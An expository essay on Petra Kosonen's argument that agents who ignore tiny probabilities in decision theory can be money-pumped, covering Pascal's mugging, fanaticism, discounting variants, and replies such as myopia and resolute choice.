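# Petra Kosonen on Ignoring Tiny Probabilities and Money Pumps

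## Pascal's mugging and the proposal to ignore tiny probabilities

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. An unarmed stranger asks a passer-by for his wallet and promises to repay him, by magic, with an astronomically large reward. The reward will almost certainly never come, but under the standard theory of rational choice, the passer-by should hand over the wallet if the promised reward is large enough. Some philosophers conclude that a rational agent should treat very small probabilities as zero. Petra Kosonen argues that an agent who does this will knowingly accept trades that leave it paying for something it could have kept for free. She also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities would not defeat longtermism, roughly the view that the far future matters most in our most important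 decisions.

Kosonen earned her doctorate at Oxford, worked at the University of Texas at Austin, and then became a postdoctoral fellow at Stockholm University. Her argument about costly trades appeared in her thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), and in a journal article, *Probability discounting and money pumps* (2024). A 2023 working paper she wrote for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute covers longtermism but not these trades.

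### The mugger's arithmetic

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). In his version, the stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. The arrows are a notation for very fast growth. Even 3^^^3, with one arrow fewer, is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion threes high. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, was thinking of a machine that assigns higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. Since 3^^^^3 can be written in a few symbols, the stakes grow far faster than the probability shrinks, and someone could control the machine's decisions with a one-sentence bluff.

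Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the case as a dialogue with Blaise Pascal as the victim, a reward in place of the threat, and numbers one can follow. The ten livres in Pascal's wallet are worth one happy day to him, or 1 unit of utility. He puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days (10¹⁸). To get the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For handing over the wallet that gives

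10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99,

against 0 for keeping it. So Pascal pays.

More scepticism would not have protected Pascal from the mugging. Had he put the probability at 1 in 10³⁰, the mugger could have offered 10³² happy days, and the expected value would have been the same. This works because Pascal's utility is unbounded, with each further happy day worth as much to him as the last. He could still escape if his probability fell faster than the promised reward grew, and Robin Hanson has suggested why it might. In a world with enormous numbers of people, hardly anyone can have power over all the rest, so we should lower the probability of a claim to such power in proportion to their number. Kosonen points out that this reply is weaker when the mugger offers a long life to the victim himself, since it is less surprising for someone to have great control over his own future.

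Pascal's choice reflects a general view that philosophers call fanaticism. According to this view, for any probability p above zero, however small, and any finite utility u, however large, there is a utility U big enough that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than u for certain. The name is unkind, but there are serious arguments for the view. One is a story that Kosonen retells in *Expected Value Fanaticism* (2025). A man has one year to live. The devil offers him ten happy years instead, with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. He accepts. The devil then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on, each time multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each offer looks better than the one before. But after some 50,000 trades, the man has a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of living for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and he almost certainly dies immediately.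 Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either find a step where no increase in the reward could make up for a tiny drop in probability, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

Philosophers have responded to the mugger in three main ways. Some accept fanaticism and conclude that a large enough promise is worth paying for. Others hold that utility is bounded above and below, so no promise can make up for a small enough probability. The rest ignore tiny probabilities, which is the oldest of the three responses.

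### From Bernoulli to Monton and Smith

In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed a gamble that was later simplified into the St. Petersburg game. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and if that takes n tosses the prize is 2ⁿ dollars. The chance of needing exactly n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, so each length of the game adds one dollar to the expected prize, and the total is infinite. Nicolaus observed that no sensible person would give even 20 coins to play. His cousin Daniel Bernoulli explained this by the declining value of extra money, but that explanation fails if the prize is something that may not lose value this way, such as days of life. Nicolaus proposed instead that "cases which have a very small probability must be neglected and counted for nulls", a remark that Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting* dates to 1714.

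Ignoring tiny probabilities gives the game a reasonable price. Someone who ignores every probability below 1 in 10,000 counts only the first thirteen possible lengths of the game. Each adds a dollar to the expected value, so they would pay up to about $13 to play.

Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, revived the proposal to ignore tiny probabilities and holds that rationality requires it. He objects that in cases like these, expected utility maximisers will needlessly, and with high probability, end up "poor and on death's door". This objection also weakens a common defence of expected utility, that it does best on average over many choices. Kosonen notes that this defence depends on which gambles come up. If a win is so improbable that it will almost surely never happen, even over a very long series of offers, refusing them all is overwhelmingly likely to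 be the better policy.

In 2014, Nicholas J. J. Smith made the weaker claim that a rational agent may ignore tiny probabilities but need not. He wanted a reasonable value for the Pasadena game, which is related to the St. Petersburg game and has no single expected value. He also lets the threshold vary between situations, and in a gamble with finitely many outcomes, it could be lower than the probability of every outcome. An agent who set it that low would still pay Bostrom's mugger. Monton's version is therefore the one that answers the original problem, and "discounter" here means someone who follows a rule like his.

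Those who propose ignoring tiny probabilities disagree about how small is small enough. The naturalist Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, which he reckoned was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a chance reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, because he thought nobody would worry about it. Monton's threshold is far lower, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, because he treats a run of at least fifty tails from a fair coin as negligible. (The exact chance of such a run is nearer 1 in 1.1 quadrillion, but the difference doesn't matter here.) He does not think there is one correct threshold, and he allows each person to set their own, within reason.

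Pascal can keep his wallet under Monton's threshold, but only narrowly, because the mugger's probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion is just five times smaller than the threshold. With any threshold, a discounter with unbounded utility is as fanatical as anyone about probabilities just above it. She would give up any sure good for a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of something good enough. If paying at 1 in 10 quadrillion is absurd, it is hard to see why that would be sensible. A vague threshold, as Kosonen allows, might soften the problem. Raising the threshold to Buffon's 1 in 10,000 would exclude more of the absurd cases, but many people would pay something to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death.

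### Small probabilities of what?

Suppose the threshold is settled. The discounter still has to decide what it applies to, and the obvious answer goes wrong.

Under Naive Discounting, an agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities until they sum to one, and then maximises expected utility. Suppose a house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. With Buffon's threshold, the owner counts this risk if she treats "a fire this year" as one outcome. If she lists the fires by date instead, she has 365 outcomes with a chance of about 1 in 365,000 each, and she ignores all of them, even though the house is just as likely to burn down.

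A natural repair is to count two outcomes as the same whenever the agent is indifferent between them. This handles the fire case, since an owner who does not care about the date again has one fire to consider. It does not handle Kosonen's example of a dart thrown at a board on which every point yields a different utility. Each point has probability zero, so a naive discounter has to ignore every possible result, and lowering her threshold does not help as long as it stays above zero. The discounter needs a procedure for telling harmless cases of this sort from troublesome ones, and Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that any such procedure either brings back fanatical verdicts as bad as the original ones or produces cyclic preferences.

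Naive discounting also violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every state of the world and better in at least one. Suppose two buttons are both free to press. One has a 1 in a million chance of saving a life and the other does nothing. With Buffon's threshold, a naive discounter ignores that chance and is indifferent between the buttons, although the first is never worse and might save a life.

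She might use the ignored outcomes to break ties. That solves the problem with the life-saving button, but Kosonen describes a case in which it is not enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.03, to keep the arithmetic easy, and utility equals dollars.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Prospect A | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect B | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

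The chance of $100 is 0.01 in A and 0.02 in B, so the discounter ignores that outcome in both and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A's chance of $10 becomes 0.50/0.99, which makes A worth about $5.05. B's becomes 0.49/0.98, which makes B worth exactly $5. Since the two values differ, a tie-breaking rule doesn't apply, and she picks A even though B pays $90 more in state 2 and the same in every other state.

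Tail Discounting avoids both faults. The discounter ranks a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, removes probability equal to the threshold from each end, and rescales the rest. If two prospects then tie, she compares their ordinary expected utilities. Whether she ignores an outcome now depends on its place in the ranking, so dividing it more finely makes no difference. The 365 fires rank together at the bad end with a combined chance of 1 in 1,000, so a threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes only the worst tenth of them. In the table, A and B each keep a 0.48 chance of $10 out of a remaining 0.94, which is worth about $5.11. Because they tie, she compares their ordinary expected utilities and chooses B, by $6.90 to $6.00. The life-saving button also wins on the tie-break.

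Even tail discounting does not always keep Pascal from handing over his wallet. If he thinks he has a real chance of heaven, then a thousand quadrillion happy days is no longer at the extreme end of what might happen to him, so he would have to take the mugger's offer into account.

A different approach is State Discounting, under which the discounter ignores states of the world, rather than outcomes, whose probability is below the threshold.

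### The axioms and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that expected utility theory follows from four axioms about preference. Completeness means that, given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. To state the other two axioms, let X ≻ Y mean that the agent prefers X to Y, and let XpZ be a prospect that gives X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p.

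**Independence.** If X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ whenever 0 < p ≤ 1. Someone who prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the prospect is the same.

**Continuity.** If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ. That is, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some mixture is worse.

An agent who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. A discounter does not choose that way, so she must violate at least one axiom, and Kosonen argues that she violates both Independence and Continuity. In outline, she violates Independence because folding a gamble into a larger lottery shrinks all its probabilities, so a possibility she would consider in the gamble alone can fall below her threshold in the larger lottery.

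She might be unmoved by this, since an axiom is only a principle and she may find fanaticism harder to accept than a violation of Independence. A money pump is meant to show what she loses by violating it. It is a series of choices in which an agent, following her own preferences, pays for something she could have kept for free. The simplest money pump exploits cyclic preferences. In *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, Levy (2014) explains that someone who prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a may pay for trade after trade and end up with what she started with.

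In another of Kosonen's examples, State Discounting can produce such a circle. A machine draws a number from 1 to 100, and the discounting threshold is 0.02. Prospect A pays $1,000 if the number is 1 or 2 and nothing otherwise. Prospect B always pays $10. Prospect C pays $1,000 if the number is 1 and $1 otherwise. The discounter compares two prospects at a time and treats numbers as a single state when they lead to the same pair of payoffs.

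- She prefers A to B. The numbers 1 and 2 form one state with probability 0.02, which just counts, and A is worth $20.
- She prefers B to C. The number 1 is now a state of its own, with probability 0.01, so she ignores it, and $10 beats $1.
- She prefers C to A. The numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, she ignores both, and $1 beats nothing.

If she holds A, she will pay ten cents to swap it for C, ten more to swap C for B, and ten more to get A back. She is then thirty cents poorer and holds what she had at the start.

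This pump works only on someone who fails to look ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and knows that a refusal ends the trading. She can then use backward induction, which means working out what she would choose later and using that to decide what to choose now. At the last offer she would swap B for A, so accepting the second offer would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up with C for ten cents, which she is happy to pay. She accepts the first offer, refuses the second, and ends up with something she prefers to what she began with.

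But foresight does not protect agents from every money pump. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) present a pump that works on agents with circular preferences even when they use backward induction. They also address the objection that backward induction seems to assume an agent would still trust her future rationality at points she could reach only by acting irrationally. This objection does not arise in problems where backward induction prescribes, at every choice, a move that ends the sequence. Kosonen's pump for Independence also targets agents who look ahead, and it works on tail discounters, whose preferences need not be circular.

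## Two series of trades in which a discounter overpays

Kosonen gives a money pump for each of the two axioms that discounters violate. Suppose an agent practises Naive Discounting with a threshold of 1%. She counts a probability of exactly 1%, ignores anything lower, and values each dollar as one unit of utility. This threshold and the sums of money below are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Kosonen states both pumps in general terms, and they work just as well with a far lower threshold.

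According to Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a case like this shows that an agent is irrational only if she knows the whole series of offers in advance, since losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't a sign of irrationality. Her loss can be however small. It also doesn't matter how unlikely she is to meet someone who would exploit her this way, because Gustafsson thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on the situations she happens to face.

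### The Continuity Money Pump

Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being void. If it is valid, it has a 1% chance of winning $10,000. Her overall chance of winning is 0.999%, so she ignores it and values the ticket at nothing. An exploiter offers to replace it with a ticket that cannot be void, for a fee of $50. The new ticket has a 1% chance of winning, which is just high enough for her to count. She values it at $100, or $50 after the fee, so she accepts. In ordinary expected value, the old ticket was worth $99.90 and the new one is worth $100, so she has paid $50 for an improvement worth ten cents.

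In 999 cases out of 1,000, the old ticket would have been valid anyway, so the exploiter has taken $50 for nothing. He can also lower the chance of a void ticket to one in a million, and the discounter will still pay $50 for an improvement worth a hundredth of a cent.

Let t be the discounter's threshold, and let Aₜ be a prospect that gives a very good outcome with probability t and otherwise nothing. Let B be a good outcome for certain (say $50) and C nothing for certain. The discounter prefers B to C, and if the very good outcome is good enough, she prefers Aₜ to B. Continuity then requires some mixture of Aₜ and C to be better than B. But a mixture that gives Aₜ with probability p gives the very good outcome with probability p × t, which is below t whenever p is less than 1. She therefore ignores the very good outcome in every such mixture and prefers B to all of them.

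The discounter would rather have a 1% chance of $10 than a 0.999% chance of any larger prize, even $10 billion. In the story of the devil at the deathbed, she would accept the first 4,602 offers one by one and refuse the next, however many years it added. Anti-Timidity is Kosonen's name for the principle that a large enough reward can make up for any tiny drop in probability. A discounter has to reject this principle at her threshold.

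### Moving the threshold and breaking ties

The discounter could also ignore a probability of exactly 1%, so that she counts only probabilities above 1%. Any probability she counts can then be reduced slightly and still count. A 1.1% chance, for example, stays above 1% when multiplied by 0.95. Some mixtures with C now keep their value, so this violation of Continuity disappears.

However, she now violates a related axiom called Mixture Continuity. It requires the set of probabilities p for which the mixture XpZ is at least as good as Y to be closed, meaning that it contains its own end points. The set for which Y is at least as good as XpZ must also be closed. Suppose X is $10,000, Y is $50 and Z is nothing. This discounter prefers a chance of $10,000 to a sure $50 whenever the chance is above 1%, but gives it no value at exactly 1%. The first set therefore doesn't contain its lower end point,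 1%.

The exploiter can avoid this problem by choosing his numbers in a different order. He first fixes the chance of a void ticket, say at 1 in 1,000. He then picks a chance of winning close enough to the threshold, such as 1.001%. The old ticket now wins with probability 0.999 × 1.001%, which is just under 1%, so she values it at nothing. She values the replacement at $100.10 and pays $50 for it, although it again adds only about ten cents in expected value.

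Another repair brings back a violation of Continuity itself. A naive discounter may want to break ties by statewise dominance, as with the life-saving button, but Kosonen shows that this doesn't work. Consider these three prospects:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Prospect D | $10,000 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect D⁻ | $9,990 | $100 | $0 |
| Prospect C | $0 | $0 | $0 |

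The discounter ignores the large prizes in state 1 and rescales the other probabilities, so D and D⁻ are both worth $50.25 to her. The tie-breaking rule favours D, which pays $10 more in state 1. She also prefers D⁻ to C. By Continuity, some mixture of D and C should then be better than D⁻. But any chance of C, however small, lowers her chance of winning $100 and makes the mixture worth less than $50.25 to her. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of C, for example, it is worth $50.20. Since the mixture and D⁻ are not tied, the tie-breaking rule doesn't apply, and she prefers D⁻.

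She might reply that a 1 in 1,000 chance of C is below her threshold, so she should ignore it. D⁻ and the mixture would then tie. If she broke the tie by ordinary expected value, she would prefer the mixture whenever the chance of C was below 1 in 2,000. Kosonen answers that a naive discounter ignores improbable outcomes, and C's outcome, getting nothing, is not improbable because D already gives nothing 49.5% of the time. A state discounter might be able to ignore the chance of C, but Kosonen finds that every version of State Discounting she considers leads to either circular preferences or violations of statewise dominance.

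An exploiter would earn little from this violation. Suppose the agent holds a mixture with a 1 in 10,000 chance of C, and the exploiter swaps it for D⁻. The exploiter gains $10 only in state 1, which is worth five cents in expectation, and the swap costs him one cent in expectation.

### How serious is the first pump?

The discounter has two better replies to the trade with the lottery tickets. She can say her threshold is vague. Then there is no exact point at which a chance goes from worthless to worth $100, and it is less clear that she would pay $50 to go from 0.999% to 1%. She can also reduce probabilities just above the threshold without reducing them to zero, a proposal Monton discusses in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*.

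Kosonen calls this second reply a partial solution, because a larger prize may make up for the reduced probability. That seems right if there is still a jump at the threshold. Suppose the agent treats a 1% chance as if it were 0.01%, and any lower chance as zero. With a prize of $1 million, she again values a 1% chance at $100, and the exploiter can again sell her as small an improvement as he likes.

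A smooth reduction works better. If she treats 1% as zero, 1.5% as 1%, and 2% as 2%, with a straight line in between, she will never pay more than about twice what a small improvement is worth in ordinary expected value. Raising the prize doesn't change this, because it increases her payment and the value of the improvement in the same proportion.

Kosonen thinks this pump is the less serious of the two, because the agent's money does buy her a slightly higher chance of winning. An expected utility maximiser with unbounded utility will also accept gambles that are arbitrarily close to a certain loss, as Pascal does when he hands over his wallet. Unlike the maximiser, the discounter will pay a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small increase in the probability of a fixed prize, even though she set out to ignore tiny probabilities.

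Gustafsson describes a pump of the same form as "almost a money-pump argument". It relies on the principle that it is irrational to pay a fixed sum for only an arbitrarily small chance of getting anything in return. He finds this principle compelling, but concedes that it may be less plausible than the principle that one should not pay for what one could have kept for free. Violating Continuity can also look quite sensible. In one of his examples, someone prefers two candy bars to one, but won't accept any risk of sudden death, however small, to get the second.

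### The Independence Money Pump

In the series of trades involving Independence, the discounter pays and gets nothing in return. Suppose she can choose between $100 for certain and a 50% chance of $1,000. Both probabilities are far above her threshold, so she values the gamble at $500 and prefers it.

Now suppose she has only a 1.5% chance of getting whichever option she picks, and otherwise gets nothing. The sure $100 becomes a 1.5% chance of $100, which is worth $1.50 to her. The gamble becomes a 0.75% chance of $1,000, which she ignores. She now prefers the $100. Independence rules out this reversal, because the change adds the same 98.5% chance of nothing to both options.

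The general condition is simple. Let q be the gamble's probability of the very good outcome, where q is above the threshold t but less than 1, and suppose she prefers the gamble to the sure thing. Her preference reverses if she has a probability p of getting her chosen option such that

p × q < t ≤ p.

This means p must be at least t but less than t/q. Since q is less than 1, t/q is greater than t, so there is always a suitable p, however low the threshold. In the example, p must be at least 1% but less than 2%. If she also ignores a probability of exactly t, p must be greater than t and at most t/q.

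People who are not discounters often violate Independence too, but usually in the opposite direction. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who prefers a sure $1 million to a 1 in 2 chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. She also prefers a 1 in 3 chance of $3 million to a 2 in 3 chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. A discounter instead goes for the larger prize when her chances of winning it are good and gives up on it when they are poor.

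An exploiter can turn the discounter's reversal into a money pump. Suppose she starts with a 1.5% chance of $100, which depends on a draw. Before the draw, the exploiter offers to leave her alone if she pays him $1. If she refuses and then wins the draw, he will offer to swap her $100 for a 50% chance of $1,000. She knows all of this in advance.

| Her choices | If she wins the draw (1.5%) | If she loses it (98.5%) | Value to her before the draw |
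|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $100 | $0 | $1.50 |
| Refuse to pay, then swap | 50% chance of $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay $1 now | $99 | −$1 | $0.50 |

The discounter reasons that if she won, she would swap the certain $100 for the gamble, which she prefers. So if she refuses to pay now, she effectively has a 0.75% chance of $1,000, which she values at nothing. If she pays, she has a prospect worth 50 cents to her, so she pays.

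Whether she wins or loses the draw, she ends up $1 poorer than if she had refused both offers. Unlike the agent who paid $50 for a better ticket, she gets no higher chance of winning anything in return. She has paid only to stop herself from making a trade that she would want to make. That trade would also have been good by ordinary expected value, raising the value of her prospect from $1.50 to $7.50.

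The pump also works on a tail discounter, though the price has to be lower. She has a 1.5% chance of $100, but she removes the best 1 percentage point of probability, which leaves a 0.5% chance. After she rescales the remaining probabilities, the prospect is worth about 51 cents to her, so she would pay 25 cents to stop the later swap.

The replies to the first pump don't help much here. If the threshold is vague, the exploiter can choose probabilities well above and well below it. Suppose the discounter clearly counts anything above 2%, clearly ignores anything below 0.5%, and is unsure in between. She prefers a 10% chance of $10,000 to a sure $100. But if she has only a 4% chance of getting the option she chooses, she compares a 0.4% chance of $10,000, which she ignores, with a 4% chance of $100, which she counts, so she now prefers the $100. Reducing the probabilities smoothly doesn't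 help much either. If she treats 1.5% as 1%, her original 1.5% chance of $100 is still worth $1 to her, and she would pay 50 cents to protect it.

The pump requires few assumptions beyond the reversal. One is that if the discounter prefers one prospect to another, she would pay some small price to get the one she prefers. Gustafsson distinguishes several versions of Independence and uses extra premises, including Completeness and Transitivity, to defend the stronger ones. The argument against the discounter does not require those premises, because she violates even the weakest version, which only forbids a strict reversal of preference. In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen likewise bases her conclusion against discounting on the pump for Independence.

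### Can she trust herself after a mistake?

The argument depends on the agent's prediction that she would swap the $100 for the gamble. Ken Binmore's 1987 objection to trusting one's later rationality applies here. If paying $1 now is rational, she will face the later offer only after choosing irrationally. If she thought she might then choose irrationally again and keep the $100, refusing to pay could look better to her than paying, and the money pump would fail.

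Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's answer applies here because every move that backward induction recommends ends the sequence. Once the agent has paid or swapped, she has no more choices to make. We need only assume that she chooses rationally, and expects to do so, at any point she can reach without an irrational move.

Suppose it is rational for her to refuse to pay. Then she can reach the later offer without an irrational move, so she knows she would choose rationally there. Given her preferences, she would swap. But then refusing is worth nothing to her, while paying is worth 50 cents, so refusing is not rational, which contradicts the supposition. Refusing is therefore irrational, and the proof requires no assumption about what she would do after a mistake.

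Gustafsson and Rabinowicz consider the worry that paying in their own pump is also irrational, so that the agent goes wrong whatever she does. Their answer applies here too. Nothing prevents the discounter from expecting that she would swap later, and if she does expect it, paying is the better choice. The same reasoning fails for an older money pump by Rabinowicz, in which the exploiter keeps making offers after the agent has accepted one.

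Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, use the same weaker assumption against a different kind of agent. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers to bet when she knows the chances. Suppose one urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls and another contains red and black balls in unknown proportions. Whether she is betting on red or on black, she prefers to bet on the known urn. One ball is drawn from each urn, and she learns whether the two match in colour. Elga and Gustafsson prove that for at least one of the colours, she will no longer prefer the known urn, whichever answer she gets.

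Elga and Gustafsson build their pump on this change. The agent starts with a bet on the known urn that carries a small penalty, just large enough that she would swap it for the other bet if she learned whether the balls match. She foresees this and pays a little more to avoid learning it, though she could have kept her original bet for free. As in Kosonen's pump, she pays at the start to prevent a later swap, and the proof assumes nothing about her choices after an irrational move. Elga and Gustafsson do not discuss discounters, and they acknowledge that many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability still need answers. But their result suggests that the pump for Independence can do without the assumption Binmore questioned.

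A discounter might also reject the assumption in both proofs that an agent facing a later offer considers only the options still open to her and which of them she prefers. Gustafsson calls this Decision-Tree Separability. If the agent could instead stick to an earlier plan to keep the $100, she could refuse both offers and save her dollar.

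## Can a discounter avoid the loss?

The discounter pays her dollar only because she foresees the later swap, so the simplest way to save it is to stop looking ahead.

### Choosing without foresight

A myopic agent takes whatever looks best now, without considering what she will do later. A myopic discounter sees a 1.5% chance of $100 that she can keep for free, so she doesn't pay to protect it. If she wins the draw, she swaps the $100 for the 50% chance of $1,000. The exploiter gains nothing, and the discounter does well by ordinary expected value.

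Kosonen answers by reversing the pump. The agent starts with a 1.5% chance of playing the gamble. This gives her a 0.75% chance of $1,000, which she ignores. For $1, the exploiter offers to replace the gamble with a sure $100 if she wins the draw. She values that at $1.50, or 50 cents after the fee, so she accepts. If she wins, he offers to swap the $100 for the original gamble, a 50% chance of $1,000, and she accepts again. She ends up with the prospect she started with, but $1 poorer whatever happens.

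If she had looked ahead, she would have avoided this loss, because she would have seen that she was paying a dollar for the gamble she already had. So an exploiter who knows whether she looks ahead can choose the pump that works on her.

Myopia is a poor policy in any case. A myopic agent with a bad prospect would refuse to swap it for a terrible one, even if she knew she could then exchange the terrible one for an excellent one. Myopia can also lead a discounter to gamble on the tiny probabilities she meant to ignore. In one of Kosonen's examples, the agent first accepts a 1% chance of winning $10 and a 99% chance of losing a cent. If she wins, she can swap the $10 for a 1% chance of $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing $10. If she wins again, she can swap the $10,000 for a 1% chance of $10 million and a 99% chance of losing $10,000. Each offer looks good when it comes, so she accepts it,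 and this leaves her with only a one-in-a-million chance of a gain. If she had looked ahead, she would have stopped after winning the $10.

### Resolute choice

A resolute agent sticks to her earlier plan unless something unexpected happens. Before the draw, the discounter's best plan is to refuse both offers. If she wins, she keeps the $100, even though she would normally prefer the gamble. Kosonen grants that a discounter could accept this, and plenty of people would take the sure $100 anyway.

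Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, raises a general doubt about resolute choice. He finds it easy to see why we should stick to a plan when weakness of will tempts us to drop it, but much harder to see why someone's earlier preferences should override those she now rationally has. Kosonen's main objection doesn't depend on this doubt, because she describes a case in which keeping to the plan would be disastrous.

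A discounter with the same 1% threshold would much rather have nothing than E, a gamble with a 49% chance of losing $1 million and a 51% chance of gaining $1. Suppose she has only a 2% chance of facing E and otherwise gains $1. She can plan to keep E if it comes up, or to swap it for nothing.

| Her plan | Loses $1 million | Gains $1 | Gets nothing | Value to her | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
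| Keep E | 0.98% | 99.02% | 0% | $1.00 | about −$9,799 |
| Swap E for nothing | 0% | 98% | 2% | $0.98 | $0.98 |

She ignores the 0.98% chance of the loss, so keeping E looks two cents better. An exploiter can use this against her by offering to leave her alone for one cent. He tells her that if she refuses and E comes up, he will let her swap it for free. She knows she would take that swap, so refusing is worth 98 cents to her and paying is worth 99. She therefore pays a cent to prevent the offer of a free swap, which would have spared her a 49% chance of losing a million dollars if E came up.

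A resolute discounter saves the cent by refusing both offers. But then, if E happens, she has to keep the gamble even though she could get out of it for free. Kosonen comments that "no reasonable theory recommends making this choice". The possible loss can be as large as we like, and the possible gain as small. Kosonen sets the chance of loss below one half so that the example also works against people who ignore improbable states rather than improbable outcomes. Against a naive discounter, the chance of loss could be far higher, because she would also ignore a 1% chance of facing a gamble with a 99% chance of the loss.

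This makes resolute choice less useful to discounters than to others who violate Independence. Someone who violates Independence because she especially values certainty can be resolute without committing herself to anything like E.

### Locking in the gamble

A discounter might accept losing a cent rather than be resolute. Kosonen thinks the example still counts against the discounter, who would pay up to two cents at the start to bind herself to keep E, if she could. This shows something wrong with the discounter's preferences, whether or not anyone exploits them.

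The discounter can reply that calling this irrational assumes Independence, the axiom in dispute. When she binds herself, she accepts a 0.98% chance of the loss, not 49%. One has to apply Independence to get from "E is worse than nothing" to "a 2% chance of E is worse than a 2% chance of nothing".

I think this reply somewhat weakens the lock-in argument. We can still judge the plan directly, and taking a 0.98% chance of losing a million dollars to gain two cents seems like a terrible trade. But that may only mean that 1% is too high a threshold. With a threshold as low as Monton's, the discounter would accept E in her plan only if the chance of the loss was below that threshold, and she already believes she should ignore such chances, however bad the outcome.

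The reply is a much weaker defense of resolute choice. However low the threshold, a resolute agent who reaches E faces a 49% chance of the loss. She would rather have nothing than E, so we can say she should refuse it without appealing to Independence. She also can't say that reaching E was so unexpected that it released her from her plan. The example only works if the probability of reaching E is above her threshold, so her own rule required her to plan for it.

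### Rules about which plans to follow

Arif Ahmed (2017) proposed another policy, self-regulation, for agents with circular preferences. A self-regulating agent avoids any option that may lead, through later choices she would rationally make, to an outcome she would not pick from the full list of outcomes. In Kosonen's pump the final outcome depends on chance, so Kosonen applies the rule to plans instead. The discounter would pick the plan of refusing both offers. But if she refuses to pay, she will later swap, and if she pays, she has already accepted an offer, so neither option leads to the plan she would pick. Since the rule requires her to avoid such options only where possible, it gives her no guidance.

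She could adopt a narrower rule and refuse to pay for any plan she could keep for free. Then she doesn't pay the dollar, and she is still free to swap E for nothing. To defeat this rule, Kosonen gives the agent three options. Suppose she starts with the 0.75% chance of $1,000, which she values at nothing, and the exploiter offers her two ways to exchange it for a 1.5% chance of $100:

- For 50 cents, she gets that chance, but if she wins he will offer to swap the $100 for the 50% chance of $1,000.
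- For $1, she gets the same chance, and he will make no further offer.

The discounter knows she would accept the later swap, so if she took the cheaper deal, she would end up paying 50 cents for what she already has. Her rule forbids that but allows the more expensive deal, which gets her something she didn't have. She therefore pays $1 for a prospect that was on sale for 50 cents.

A broader rule would forbid her to pay more for any plan she could get for less. She would then refuse both deals and also escape the original pump. Kosonen finds this rule arbitrary. In the original pump, it leads the discounter to refuse a prospect worth 50 cents to her and take one worth nothing, only because the first is dominated by a plan she knows she won't carry out.

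The exploiter can also get around the rule. Suppose that paying $1 raises the discounter's chance of winning the draw from 1.5% to 1.501%. She can't get that chance for less, so neither rule about payment applies, and she pays a dollar for an improvement worth a tenth of a cent. But this is no longer pure exploitation and resembles the trade with the lottery tickets, which Kosonen considers less serious. The broader rule therefore reduces the discounter's problem, although the discounter would still need a reason besides saving money to adopt it.

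The discounter might instead deny that she made a mistake. She could say that because she would swap the $100 later, she could never have carried out the plan of refusing both offers. Her choice was between something worthless to her and something worth 50 cents, and she chose well. Kosonen replies that the money pump is an argument against her preferences. With different preferences she could have kept her original prospect for free, so she can't defend her preferences by saying that they prevented her from following the better plan. That seems right to me, because the discounter has shown only that she should pay given her preferences, not that she should have them.

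### Judging similar choices together

Yoaav Isaacs (2016) raised a different problem about series of choices, and Nicholas Smith and Monton both answered that a discounter should judge relevantly similar choices together. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* gives an example of this reasoning. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so a driver can wear a seatbelt on one 500-mile trip as part of a policy that reduces that larger risk, even if the risk on the trip itself is tiny.

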